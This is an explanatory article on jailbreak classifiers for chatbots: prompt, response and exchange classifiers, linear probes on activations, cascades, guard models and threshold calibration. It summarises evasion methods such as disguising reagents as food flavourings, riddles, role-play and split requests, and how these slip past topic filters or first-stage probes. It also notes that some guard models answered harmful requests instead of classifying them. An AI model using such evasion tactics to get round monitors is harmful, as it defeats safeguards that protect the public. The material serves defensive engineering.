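The weight ω started at 0 and reached 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At first, every token's score counted separately, which kept training stable. By the end, only the highest score so far counted, as in a live service, where a single score above the threshold ends the response.

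A classifier could correctly recognise a dangerous response but flag it too late. To check for this, the researchers took 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, cut off each one that the response classifier had flagged at the token where it did so, and had a language model judge the text that remained. In 117 cases (1.17%), a user would already have seen harmful text. Attacks that the system never flagged were a larger problem, at 3.3%.

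The software around the classifier also has to work, and testing the classifier alone would not reveal faults in that software. In the researchers' red teaming, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but an error in the service had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the response classifier flagged the output.

### The prompt, the response or the whole exchange

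A classifier that reads the prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything. It works well against plain requests, and Sharma and colleagues also trained theirs to block any prompt meant to teach the model a code, whatever the subject. But the classifier has to predict what the model will do with the prompt, which is hard when an attacker has split the request into pieces.

A classifier that reads only the response may not be able to tell what the words stand for. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, or describe a process through metaphors and riddles. Without the prompt that set up the substitution, such a response can look like a recipe or a poem. The older system relied on a separate prompt classifier to catch the setup, but attackers could hide that too. The prompt and response together contained all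 the evidence needed, but each classifier read only one of them.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then scores the response in small batches of tokens, with the whole conversation as context. The service stores the computations for text the classifier has already processed, so it doesn't have to start again with each batch. The researchers didn't need a new training method, because they found that their existing prompt classifier worked well when they gave it the response too.

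In red teaming, attackers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt in the exchange classifier as in the older pair of classifiers. The two systems protected different Claude models, so the comparison is less clean, although the researchers argue that the classifier matters much more than the model behind it. It also refused less of Anthropic's production traffic, 0.038% compared with 0.073%. Seeing both halves of a conversation seems to help with harmless cases as well as dangerous ones.

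The disadvantage was that the new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair. In that pair, a fairly capable model, Claude Haiku 3.5, read the prompts and a smaller one read the responses. Judging a response against its prompt took the more capable model, which now had to process every response as well. The increase applies only to the cost of the classifiers, so on a system where the older pair had added 24% to computing costs, the new classifier would add about 36%.

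Anthropic's present design avoids most of that extra computing by using a lightweight first check to decide which exchanges need the full classifier. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computing and a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it describes as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Only part of that drop is due to the new design. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older pair of classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic, so most of the improvement seems to have come from better training and calibration rather than from combining the prompt and the response.

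Disguise remains a problem for the exchange classifier. Such attacks also made Claude Opus 4 less capable, which gave defenders some extra protection, but that protection is disappearing. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models. The jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% in Haiku 4.5, a small model, but by only 7.7% in Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The strongest known attack on deployed classifiers evaded them almost completely with almost no loss of performance. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a capable model less useful. An operator of such a model should assume that any attack its classifier misses will produce a good answer.

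### Options for a smaller operator

Few companies can afford as much training and testing as Anthropic. The quickest alternative is to give a general-purpose language model the written rules and ask it to judge each exchange. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding worked examples to the instructions helped, but their fine-tuned classifiers, built from a smaller model, caught more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. A prompted model is still a reasonable way to try out a set of rules before paying to train a classifier.

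An operator can also use a moderation API, a classifier that another company hosts and that returns scores for a fixed set of categories. This takes little work, but the vendor chooses the categories. The OpenAI tool that Zheng and colleagues used in 2023 had no category for help with weapons. Little independent evidence exists on how these services perform under attack. Young (2025) excluded commercial services from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* because their terms restrict that kind of testing.

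Open-weight guard models are safety classifiers that anyone can download and run. The models that *TRACE* (2026) lists range in size from 0.6 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) in the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard to 20 billion in OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Both are far smaller than the leading chatbots.

An operator should probably first check whether a guard accepts the operator's own rules. Of the models in that list, gpt-oss-safeguard, Nvidia's Nemotron guard and YuFeng-XGuard accept custom risk categories, while Qwen3Guard, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma do not. *UniGuard* (2026) also distinguishes general guards for prompts and responses from guards such as DynaGuard, which are trained to detect violations of a given policy, and from guards that follow an agent's actions through a task. A company whose chatbot only produces text has little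 use for the last kind.

### How guard models cope with unfamiliar attacks

Published scores for guard models can be misleading. Young tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, most of which came from public collections, plus 145 that he wrote for the study. Many of the new prompts presented a request as research or ordinary business. Every model he compared on both sets was less accurate on the new prompts.

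| Guard model | Correct on public prompts | Correct on new prompts | Harmless prompts correctly allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

Young suspects that the models had seen some of the public prompts in training, though he admits he can't prove it. If so, the drop shows how much of a high score came from memorising them. He recommends judging guards by how well they generalise, and singles out the smaller Granite model because it lost only 6.5 points.

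That advice is risky. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were supposed to be blocked, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 93%. The model whose accuracy fell least also failed to allow about a third of the harmless prompts in the full test, so its small drop may come partly from a tendency to block prompts of any kind. The labels are also debatable. One of the new prompts Young gives as an example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many operators would be happy for their chatbot to answer. The study is better evidence that public scores are too high than of how far accuracy falls in practice, because it used so few new prompts, all in English and each a single message.

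Young also found that two of the guards sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did this in 11.1% of its responses and Nvidia's guard in 13.6%. The harm is limited if the service uses a guard's output only as a label, but the service then needs a rule for output that isn't a valid label, and the safer rule is to block the exchange.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on six threats that had got past the product of Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of the researchers. They used F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses harmful text or flags harmless text. One guard, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored between 68 and 96 on six public benchmarks. It did about as well on familiar harms in an unfamiliar form, scoring 93 on requests rewritten in classical Chinese, 86 on role-play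 and 78 on requests disguised in mathematical symbols. It did much worse on unfamiliar subjects, scoring 63 on help with gambling, 55 on misinformation that could cause physical harm and 21 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty.

The lowest of those scores probably reflects a difference in rules more than a failure of detection. There was no particular reason for a guard trained outside Sangfor to flag claims about territory, and many operators would not want it to. An operator comparing guards should therefore separate attacks that disguise something the guard already prohibits from content that only the operator prohibits. More varied training examples may help a guard catch disguised attacks, but enforcing the operator's own prohibitions requires a guard that accepts custom rules or one that the operator has trained on its own rules.

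### Fine-tuning a guard of one's own

Sangfor's experience suggests that a small classifier can be enough if staff keep it up to date. The company's classifier has 1.7 billion parameters and started with about 200,000 training records. When a new threat appears, staff confirm it and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then write around 4,000 more, half harmful and half harmless, and the company retrains the classifier on eight high-end Nvidia processors. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand.

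The harmless new examples matter at least as much as the harmful ones, because a guard can both miss harmful requests and flag harmless ones when the material is unfamiliar. Before its updates, Sangfor's guard caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling and flagged 67% of harmless role-play. The harmless gambling examples were therefore also about gambling and differed from the harmful ones only in purpose, such as requests for material discouraging people from betting. After the updates, the guard caught 99% of the harmful gambling requests and flagged under 2% of the harmless prompts in both tests.

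Each update retrains the guard from the original language model on the examples kept from every round so far, so that training on gambling doesn't make it worse at detecting role-play. The company releases a new version only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A smaller operator could adopt that check without the automation.

These figures are probably near the best case, because Ming and colleagues drew their main test sets from the company's own traffic, and the staff who defined each threat also helped to build its test. The process failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. It also handles only single prompts and single exchanges, so it would not help much against gradual persuasion over many turns.

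An operator that can fine-tune its main model can also defend it without adding a separate classifier. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained models to state the user's intent before answering. They used only 100 disguised harmful requests, along with several times as many harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the training cut the success rate of an automated attack from 88% to 19%.

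When Yeo and colleagues tested three models, no attack succeeded more than half the time. But they counted an attack as a success only when an automated judge gave the response the maximum harmfulness score of 10. Against Qwen-2.5-7B, the most effective attack reached that score 49% of the time, and its responses averaged 7.5. The method might leave fewer attacks for a classifier to catch, but these results are not good enough to make the classifier unnecessary.

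## Running classifiers in a cascade

Nearly all messages to a public chatbot are harmless, so an operator can save a lot of money by using a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens every message and an expensive one checks only those it flags. The cheap classifier can make many mistakes, as long as most of them are false alarms. When it flags a harmless chemistry question, the service uses a little more computing for a second check rather than refusing to answer.

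A classifier that refuses on its own has to leave almost all ordinary traffic alone, so the operator must set its threshold high, and some attacks get through. A first stage that only passes what it flags to a second stage can flag a tenth of all traffic without annoying users. For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations if it ran alone, and made the first stage sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute quickly rejected most of the candidates.

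### What a cascade costs

The average cost of checking an exchange is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* · *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the first stage, *c*₂ is the cost of the second, and *e* is the escalation rate, the share of exchanges that the first stage passes to the second. In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1, then

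*C* = 0.333 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The cascade therefore costs about 43% as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that cost (0.333 ÷ 0.433), because it runs on all the traffic. Halving the escalation rate would reduce the total only to 0.383, while halving the cost of the first stage would reduce it to 0.267.

By the same formula, a cascade saves money as long as *e* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, which in this case is two-thirds. Most public chatbots should stay well under that, but a service for chemists or security testers might not, because many of its ordinary conversations would look suspicious.

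Actual savings can differ from the estimate. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier Anthropic had tested earlier, but a newer second-stage model and more efficient software together accounted for a factor of three. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself, while the formula predicts 2.3. Rounding may explain the gap, or suspicious conversations may be longer than average and cost more to check. An operator planning a budget should measure the cost of the exchanges it escalates rather than assume they are typical.

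### What the first stage misses

If the first stage passes a forbidden exchange as harmless, the second stage never receives it. When both stages have to flag an exchange before the service blocks it, the recall of the whole cascade, the share of forbidden exchanges that it catches, is

*R* = *r*₁ · *r*₂

where *r*₁ is the recall of the first stage and *r*₂ is the share of escalated forbidden exchanges that the second stage catches. Since *r*₂ can't be more than 1, *R* can't be more than *r*₁.

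Suppose jailbreaks lead a chatbot to produce 1,000 forbidden responses in a month. The first stage escalates 960 of them and the second catches 95% of those, so the service blocks 912. Even a perfect second stage would block only 960, because the other 40 never reach it. An operator should therefore set the first stage's threshold by how many attacks it misses, and accept the resulting escalation rate if the budget allows.

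The operator can't find *r*₂ by testing the second stage alone, because the first stage passes on only some of the attacks. If each classifier would miss 5% of attacks and they miss the same ones, the cascade misses 5%. If they miss entirely different ones, it misses 10%. In this strict kind of cascade, classifiers with different weaknesses catch fewer attacks than classifiers with the same weaknesses, although combining their scores can reverse that.

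### How a linear probe works

Since the first stage accounts for most of the cost, the obvious way to save money is to make it nearly free. A linear probe does this by reusing work that the chatbot's main model has already done. As the model processes each token, every layer computes a long list of activations for later layers to use. The service normally discards these numbers afterwards. A probe multiplies each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

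*z*(*t*) = *w* · *a*(*t*) + *b*

Here *a*(*t*) is the list of activations at token *t*, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means the exchange is probably harmful, a negative score means it is probably harmless, and a score of zero means the probability of harm is 50%. Training the probe means finding values of *w* and *b* that give the right scores on labelled examples, without changing the main model.

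Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, or more than 20,000 times as many.

Scores for single tokens are erratic. In a live service, one high score is enough to trigger an escalation, so a single odd token could flag a harmless response. The researchers therefore trained the probe on the average of the latest 16 scores:

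*s*(*t*) = [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − 15)] / 16

If one token scores +8 and the 15 before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, and the probe still rates the text as harmless. A run of high scores would raise the average above zero. Much shorter and much longer windows worked less well. In the live service, Anthropic uses an exponential moving average, which blends each new score into a running value, because the software only has to store one number.

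Labeling whole exchanges causes the same problem for the probe as it did for the older response classifier. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same chemistry lesson, then one turns to making a weapon and the other to homework. If training weights every token equally, the shared opening is labeled harmful in one example and harmless in the other. The probe would minimize its error by rating the opening 50% likely to be harmful, and so would give high scores to ordinary chemistry lessons.

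To avoid this, the researchers gave most of the weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. At the setting they used, the loss, the total penalty that training tries to reduce, was

*L* = Σ *v*(*t*) · ℓ[*y*, *s*(*t*)], where *v*(*t*) = exp[*s*(*t*)] / Σ exp[*s*(*u*)]

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a score that disagrees with the label. The second sum runs over every scored token *u* in the exchange, so the weights *v*(*t*) add up to 1. These softmax weights grow exponentially with the score.

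Suppose the exchange about a weapon scores −3 during the chemistry lesson and +3 once the dangerous instructions begin. Each token in the dangerous part then has about 400 times the weight of a token in the lesson (e⁶ ≈ 403), so the probe incurs almost no penalty for rating the opening as harmless, even though the whole exchange is labeled harmful. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes false alarms, because any stretch with high scores receives most of the weight. This suits a streaming service, where a single false alarm can interrupt a response.

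Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. When the probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Using fewer layers made the results worse, as did removing either the smoothing or the softmax weighting. The probe also did worse when trained with the method Anthropic had used for its older response classifier, which gradually shifted the emphasis to the highest score so far. The probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than one about a third of that size.

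The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. That would be a serious fault if the system refused requests based on the probe's score alone, but it matters much less when a flag only leads to another check.

A probe needs access to the main model's activations. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't get them, while one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, so the operator has to train a new one whenever it changes the main model.

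### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

In the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its response. If the score passes a threshold, the service sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

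The researchers ran this system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. By those figures, the second check cleared about 99 of every 100 escalated exchanges.

The two scores work well together because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The researchers compared how different classifiers ranked the same red-team attacks. The rankings from two separate classifiers were more alike than those from the probe and the Haiku classifier, although all were trained on the same kind of data. This is probably because a separate classifier processes the text from scratch, while the probe uses what the main model has already computed about it.

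If two classifiers make the same mistakes, averaging their scores changes little. If they make different mistakes, a strong correct score can outweigh a weak wrong one. For example, a disguised recipe might score −1 on the classifier and +3 on the probe, giving a final score of 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.2. With a threshold of zero, the system would block it, although the classifier alone would have let it through. A harmless pharmacology question that scored +1 on the probe and −4 on the classifier would end at −1.25, and the user would get an answer.

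In the researchers' tests, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while combining two separate classifiers helped only modestly. They chose the best weighting for each pair using the same attacks they tested it on, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. But equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on careful tuning.

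Averaging the scores can't catch an attack that never passes the probe's threshold. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. That may be true, but the 2024 study of jailbreaks and activations found that effective jailbreaks usually weakened the model's internal signal of harm. Lowering the probe's score would help an attacker in two ways, because that score determines which exchanges get a second check and makes up more than half of the final score.

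### What each of Anthropic's systems saved

Cunningham and colleagues compared the computing that four successive systems needed, taking their version of the older pair of classifiers as 100.

| System | Computing overhead | Refusal rate on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
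| Linear probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe-based system uses the least computing power and did best in red teaming, but it would refuse about 50 exchanges in 100,000, compared with about 36 for the two-stage cascade. Each rate comes from that system's own deployment, so differences in users or in the main model may explain some of the gap. Most operators would probably accept 14 more refusals in 100,000 for better protection with an eighth of the computing power, though an operator with plenty of computing power and customers who have little patience for refusals might reasonably choose the two-stage cascade.

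Cunningham and colleagues also report a much larger saving. A cascade of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than running the Haiku classifier on everything, and it used a hundredth of the compute. But they measured this on their fixed collection of red-team exchanges, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens, and the people who wrote those attacks had no chance to adapt them to the new system.

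If the probe uses almost no compute, the formula implies that a 100-fold compute saving requires escalating only about 1% of exchanges. In production, the probe escalated 5.5%, which implies a saving of about 18-fold over running the same second stage on all traffic. The often-quoted 40-fold saving is measured against the older exchange classifier, so it also includes the gains from newer models and better software.

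### Checking the subject first

OpenAI's first stage identifies the subject of a conversation. In the system around GPT-5, a fast classifier decides whether content is related to biology, according to a description by OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues quote. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, says OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models have a similar monitor on every conversation, in which a topic classifier flags biological or cybersecurity content and a second model, trained as a "safety reasoner", then examines it. Anthropic's first stage is instead meant to detect attempts to get forbidden material.

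Recognising a subject is easier than recognising a jailbreak. A topic classifier doesn't have to decide whether somebody asking about a virus is a student or a would-be attacker, so it can be small and still catch nearly every question that is openly about biology. The disadvantage is that the escalation rate depends on what the users do for a living. Biology is probably a small part of the traffic on a general chatbot, but it might be most of the traffic on a service for laboratories, where the second stage, which takes more compute, would then run almost all the time. Cybersecurity is difficult even on a general service, because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

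Topic classifiers are also vulnerable to attackers who hide the subject. If a user gets the model to refer to reagents as food flavourings, the exchange may look like a discussion of cooking. A monitor that escalates only biology or chemistry may then not pass it on to the safety reasoner, which might have detected the disguise.

NeuralTrust describes another check in two of the GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. Classifiers read the model's activations during generation and, if harmful content seems likely, the service pauses the response while a separate check decides whether to block or resume it. As in Anthropic's cascade, a false alarm briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* states that the company applied the same safeguards to its August 2026 models.

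Few figures are available on how much such a monitor catches. OpenAI reported 84% on one test set for the monitor around ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product, according to the forum post *ChatGPT agent evals and safeguards*. If this is recall, it could come from a topic classifier that catches nearly everything and a weaker second stage, or the reverse. An operator needs separate figures for the two stages to know which to improve. The result is also too old to use as an estimate for the GPT-5.6 monitor.

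### Letting the first stage decide clear cases

In some cascades, the first stage can classify a prompt as either harmless or harmful without a second check. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a cascade on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its first stage is a probe with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if the score is above the upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model with written instructions for judging them.

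If the first stage blocks high-scoring messages without running the second, the system saves computing on obvious attacks. But it gives up one of the main advantages of a cascade, because the second stage can't correct a confident false alarm before it affects the user. The system still can't catch an attack that scores below the lower threshold, however good the second stage is.

Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report doing better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, presumably by sending it fewer than 8% of prompts. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, so Flash was not better than the probe on every kind of prompt. The uncertainty ranges for most of these results overlap, so the evidence for the low cost is much stronger than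 the evidence for better accuracy.

Their comparison of probes is more useful to somebody choosing a first stage. They trained the probes mainly on short prompts, then tested them on kinds of text that they had left out of training, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Four of the classifiers they tested had these error rates:

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe they selected | Linear probe, plain average | Linear probe, moving average |
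|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% | 1.7% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% | 5.4% |
| Attacks rewritten as natural stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% | 14.2% |
| Harmless very long prompts flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 13.6% |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns flagged | 19.7% | 11.5% | 8.2% | 75.4% |

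The plain linear probe missed almost every attack in very long prompts because it averaged its score over the whole text. A few dangerous sentences hardly affect an average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. The researchers could also have trained a probe directly on long prompts, but in their tests this was 22 times more expensive.

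The moving-average probe ranks far below the selected probe because the error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense for a probe that acts on its own, but the moving-average probe looks much better as a first stage that only escalates. It missed fewer attacks than the selected probe in three of the four tests in the table and flagged only about 1% of ordinary short prompts. However, an operator would have to pay for second checks on 14% of very long prompts, which are the most expensive to check, and on most conversations about security. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common those conversations are.

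These results don't transfer directly to Anthropic's probe, which reads every layer and uses a different training method. Kramár and colleagues used one layer and studied only prompts, so their tests don't cover disguised responses. They also say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Even so, Google has put probes informed by this work into public versions of Gemini.

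Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, describes a cascade in which one small model does both jobs. The robotics security company Alias Robotics built the model, which has about 4 billion parameters. In its fast mode, the model reads a request and gives a score without writing anything. If the score is between 0.3 and 0.7, the same model considers the request again and writes out a verdict. On 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones from WildJailbreak, a public test set of prompts written like jailbreaks, the modes compared as follows:

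| Mode | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Share needing a written verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast score, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | None |
| Fast score, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% | None |
| Cascade | 94.4% | 14.8% | About 34% |
| Written verdict for every request | 96.6% | 14.3% | 100% |

Written verdicts alone did better than the cascade on both measures, although the difference in false positives was one request out of 210. The cascade's advantage is its lower cost. On two of the company's other tasks, a fast score cost 6% and 10% as much as a written answer. If the ratio is similar for jailbreaks, the cascade costs about 40% to 44% as much as writing a verdict every time. That is close to the 43% for Anthropic's first cascade, but the second stage accounts for most of the cost in this cascade.

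The fast score alone, with a threshold of 0.2, caught slightly more harmful requests than the cascade and flagged only about three more harmless ones, without any written verdicts. This makes the cascade look less worthwhile. Part of the problem may be how the cascade combines its thresholds. Outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7, it flags anything that scores above 0.2. It therefore flags a request that scores 0.25 with no second check, while a more suspicious one at 0.5 gets a second check that could clear it. Starting the range at 0.2 would remove that anomaly but would require more written verdicts.

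Across the company's tasks, the cascade did best when the two modes were about equally good and made different mistakes. In reviewing source code for vulnerabilities, the fast score reached 84.1% balanced accuracy, the written verdict 88.8% and the cascade 90.2%. In judging penetration test findings, the fast score reached 83.3%, the written verdict 95.8% and the cascade only 87.5%. An operator whose second stage is much better than its first should expect to lose some accuracy in return for the saving.

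Another of Mayoral-Vilches's tests shows that a poorly chosen threshold can make a good first stage miss most attacks. The fast score separated text containing indirect prompt injections from harmless text almost perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5, fixed before the test, it flagged only 21 of 165 attacks. Most of the attacks scored below 0.5, and the harmless texts scored lower still. A cascade that used that score and threshold to decide what to escalate could catch at most 13% of those attacks.

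### When the first stage is confident and wrong

Sending only uncertain cases to the second stage works if the first stage's wrong answers tend to have uncertain scores, which may not be true for unfamiliar attacks. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested this with a three-stage cascade called GuardChain. A filter first looks for suspicious patterns of text. A simple classifier running on an ordinary processor then scores the prompt from 0 to 1, based mainly on the frequency of words and short phrases. It blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and sends the rest to Mamba-130M, a small neural model that runs on a graphics processor.

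On attacks from the same nine collections that supplied its training data, the simple classifier alone had an F1 score of 96.8 out of 100, close to the 97.4 of a much larger model. The full cascade sent only 1.9% of those prompts to Mamba, but adding the pattern filter reduced the score to about 91. The filter made the final decision on 18% of prompts, so the classifier could not correct the filter's mistakes.

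The researchers then trained the simple classifier on four collections and tested it on five others, which contained 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. The filter and the classifier together passed 2,307 attacks (72.2%) as harmless. Many words in the new attacks had not appeared in the training data, so the classifier gave them almost no weight. The remaining words looked harmless, and the attacks often scored too low for escalation.

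Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as confident errors that bypassed the last stage. But they also report that escalation recovered 397 of them, which suggests that fewer bypassed it. That still leaves 1,910 missed attacks, or 60% of the total. Mamba caught 97.5% of the attacks when it received every prompt, but the cascade caught only about 40%. Adding Mamba as a final stage raised the F1 score from 43.5 to 57.3, compared with 98.1 for Mamba alone. The researchers estimate that the cascade cost $3.58 per million requests, about half the $6.80 for Mamba alone.

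These F1 scores make Mamba look better than it is. Because 97% of the test prompts were attacks, a program that blocked everything would have scored 98.5. Mamba's published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts, which is too high a rate for a public chatbot. The test is good evidence that the first stage failed, but it doesn't show that Mamba should replace it.

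Widening the range of scores that trigger escalation helps a little. When the researchers extended it from 0.05 to 0.15 on either side of the midpoint, the cascade's F1 score rose from 47.8 to 57.3 on unfamiliar attacks but hardly changed on familiar ones. A wider range corrects errors on scores just outside the old one, but an operator would have to escalate almost everything to catch an attack that scores 0.02.

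A probe on activations uses much more information than a word count, so it should handle new vocabulary better. It can still fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, as the plain linear probe did on very long prompts. The operator may not notice these failures, because attacks that the first stage clears never reach the second. A cascade can therefore appear accurate and efficient while missing most attacks of a new type.

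One way to check is to run the second stage on a random sample of the exchanges that the first stage passed. If the first stage is a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges, rechecking 1% of the passed traffic would increase the cascade's compute by about a sixth. But forbidden exchanges are so rare that a random sample may contain none, so the operator should also run every newly discovered jailbreak through the first stage alone and record how many versions of it that stage escalates.

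## Setting the threshold and choosing what follows a flag

A safety classifier with a lower threshold catches more forbidden exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. No threshold avoids both mistakes, because some harmless exchanges score higher than some forbidden ones. The operator also decides what happens after a flag, which can matter as much to the user as the threshold does.

### Calibrating on ordinary conversations

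Operators usually start by deciding what share of ordinary conversations they are willing to block. They then run the classifier on a large collection of such conversations and set the threshold so that this share scores above it. Cunningham and colleagues chose 0.1% of WildChat conversations for most of the classifiers they compared. Using the same share made the comparison fair, since any classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more conversations.

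A target that low requires a lot of data. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, 0.1% is only ten, and chance alone could easily make it six or fifteen. In a sample of 100,000, the count would usually be within 20% of the true figure.

Public conversations are also only a rough guide to an operator's own traffic. Anthropic's older pair of classifiers and its exchange classifier had the same target on WildChat, but the pair refused almost twice as much as the exchange classifier on production traffic. An operator can measure the real rate with a shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores live traffic and records what it would have blocked, without changing what users receive. Anthropic measured the 0.05% flag rate of its probe-based system in a month-long shadow deployment.

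During a shadow deployment, the operator can adjust the threshold or discover that the classifier wrongly flags one profession's work before it blocks any answers. The existing defences have to stay on during this period. The method doesn't measure recall, because nobody has labelled the forbidden exchanges that the classifier missed, so the operator still needs red-team attacks to measure it. It also can't show how people will behave once the service starts blocking them. Some will reword a harmless question several times and set off several more flags.

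### Why most flags are wrong

A low flag rate can still mean that nearly all flags are mistakes. As an illustration, suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are truly forbidden, and the classifier catches 90 of those. If it flags 0.05% of all traffic, it produces 5,000 flags a day, and the share that are right is

90 / 5,000 = 1.8%

The other 4,910 flags are on harmless exchanges. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in 2,000, but there are 100,000 harmless exchanges for every forbidden one.

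For someone who has 200 harmless exchanges, the chance of at least one false flag is about

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or roughly 10%, if flags are independent. The table compares this with a flag rate of 0.38%, the figure for Anthropic's original system, keeping the same traffic and recall.

| | 0.05% flagged | 0.38% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per day | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Flags that are right | 90 (1.8%) | 90 (0.24%) |
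| Harmless exchanges flagged | 4,910 | 37,910 |
| Chance of a false flag in 200 harmless exchanges | About 10% | About 53% |

If the higher rate came from lowering the threshold of the same classifier, recall would probably rise too. But there are only ten more forbidden exchanges to catch. Even if the classifier caught them all, it would block about 3,300 more harmless exchanges for each additional forbidden one it caught. That may be acceptable, but only in the few most serious domains.

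The share of correct flags also depends on how many forbidden exchanges there are. With 1,000 a day instead of 100, about 15% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. An operator therefore can't assume that the share measured on another company's service will apply to its own.

In practice, false flags are not independent, and a few people receive most of them. A virologist may get several a day, while a history teacher may never get one. The average doesn't show this, so an operator should also check how flags are spread across accounts. A product with an overall flag rate of 0.05% can still be useless to one profession.

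### The safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request had to look very clearly safe to get through, and the company expected the extra false positives to frustrate users.

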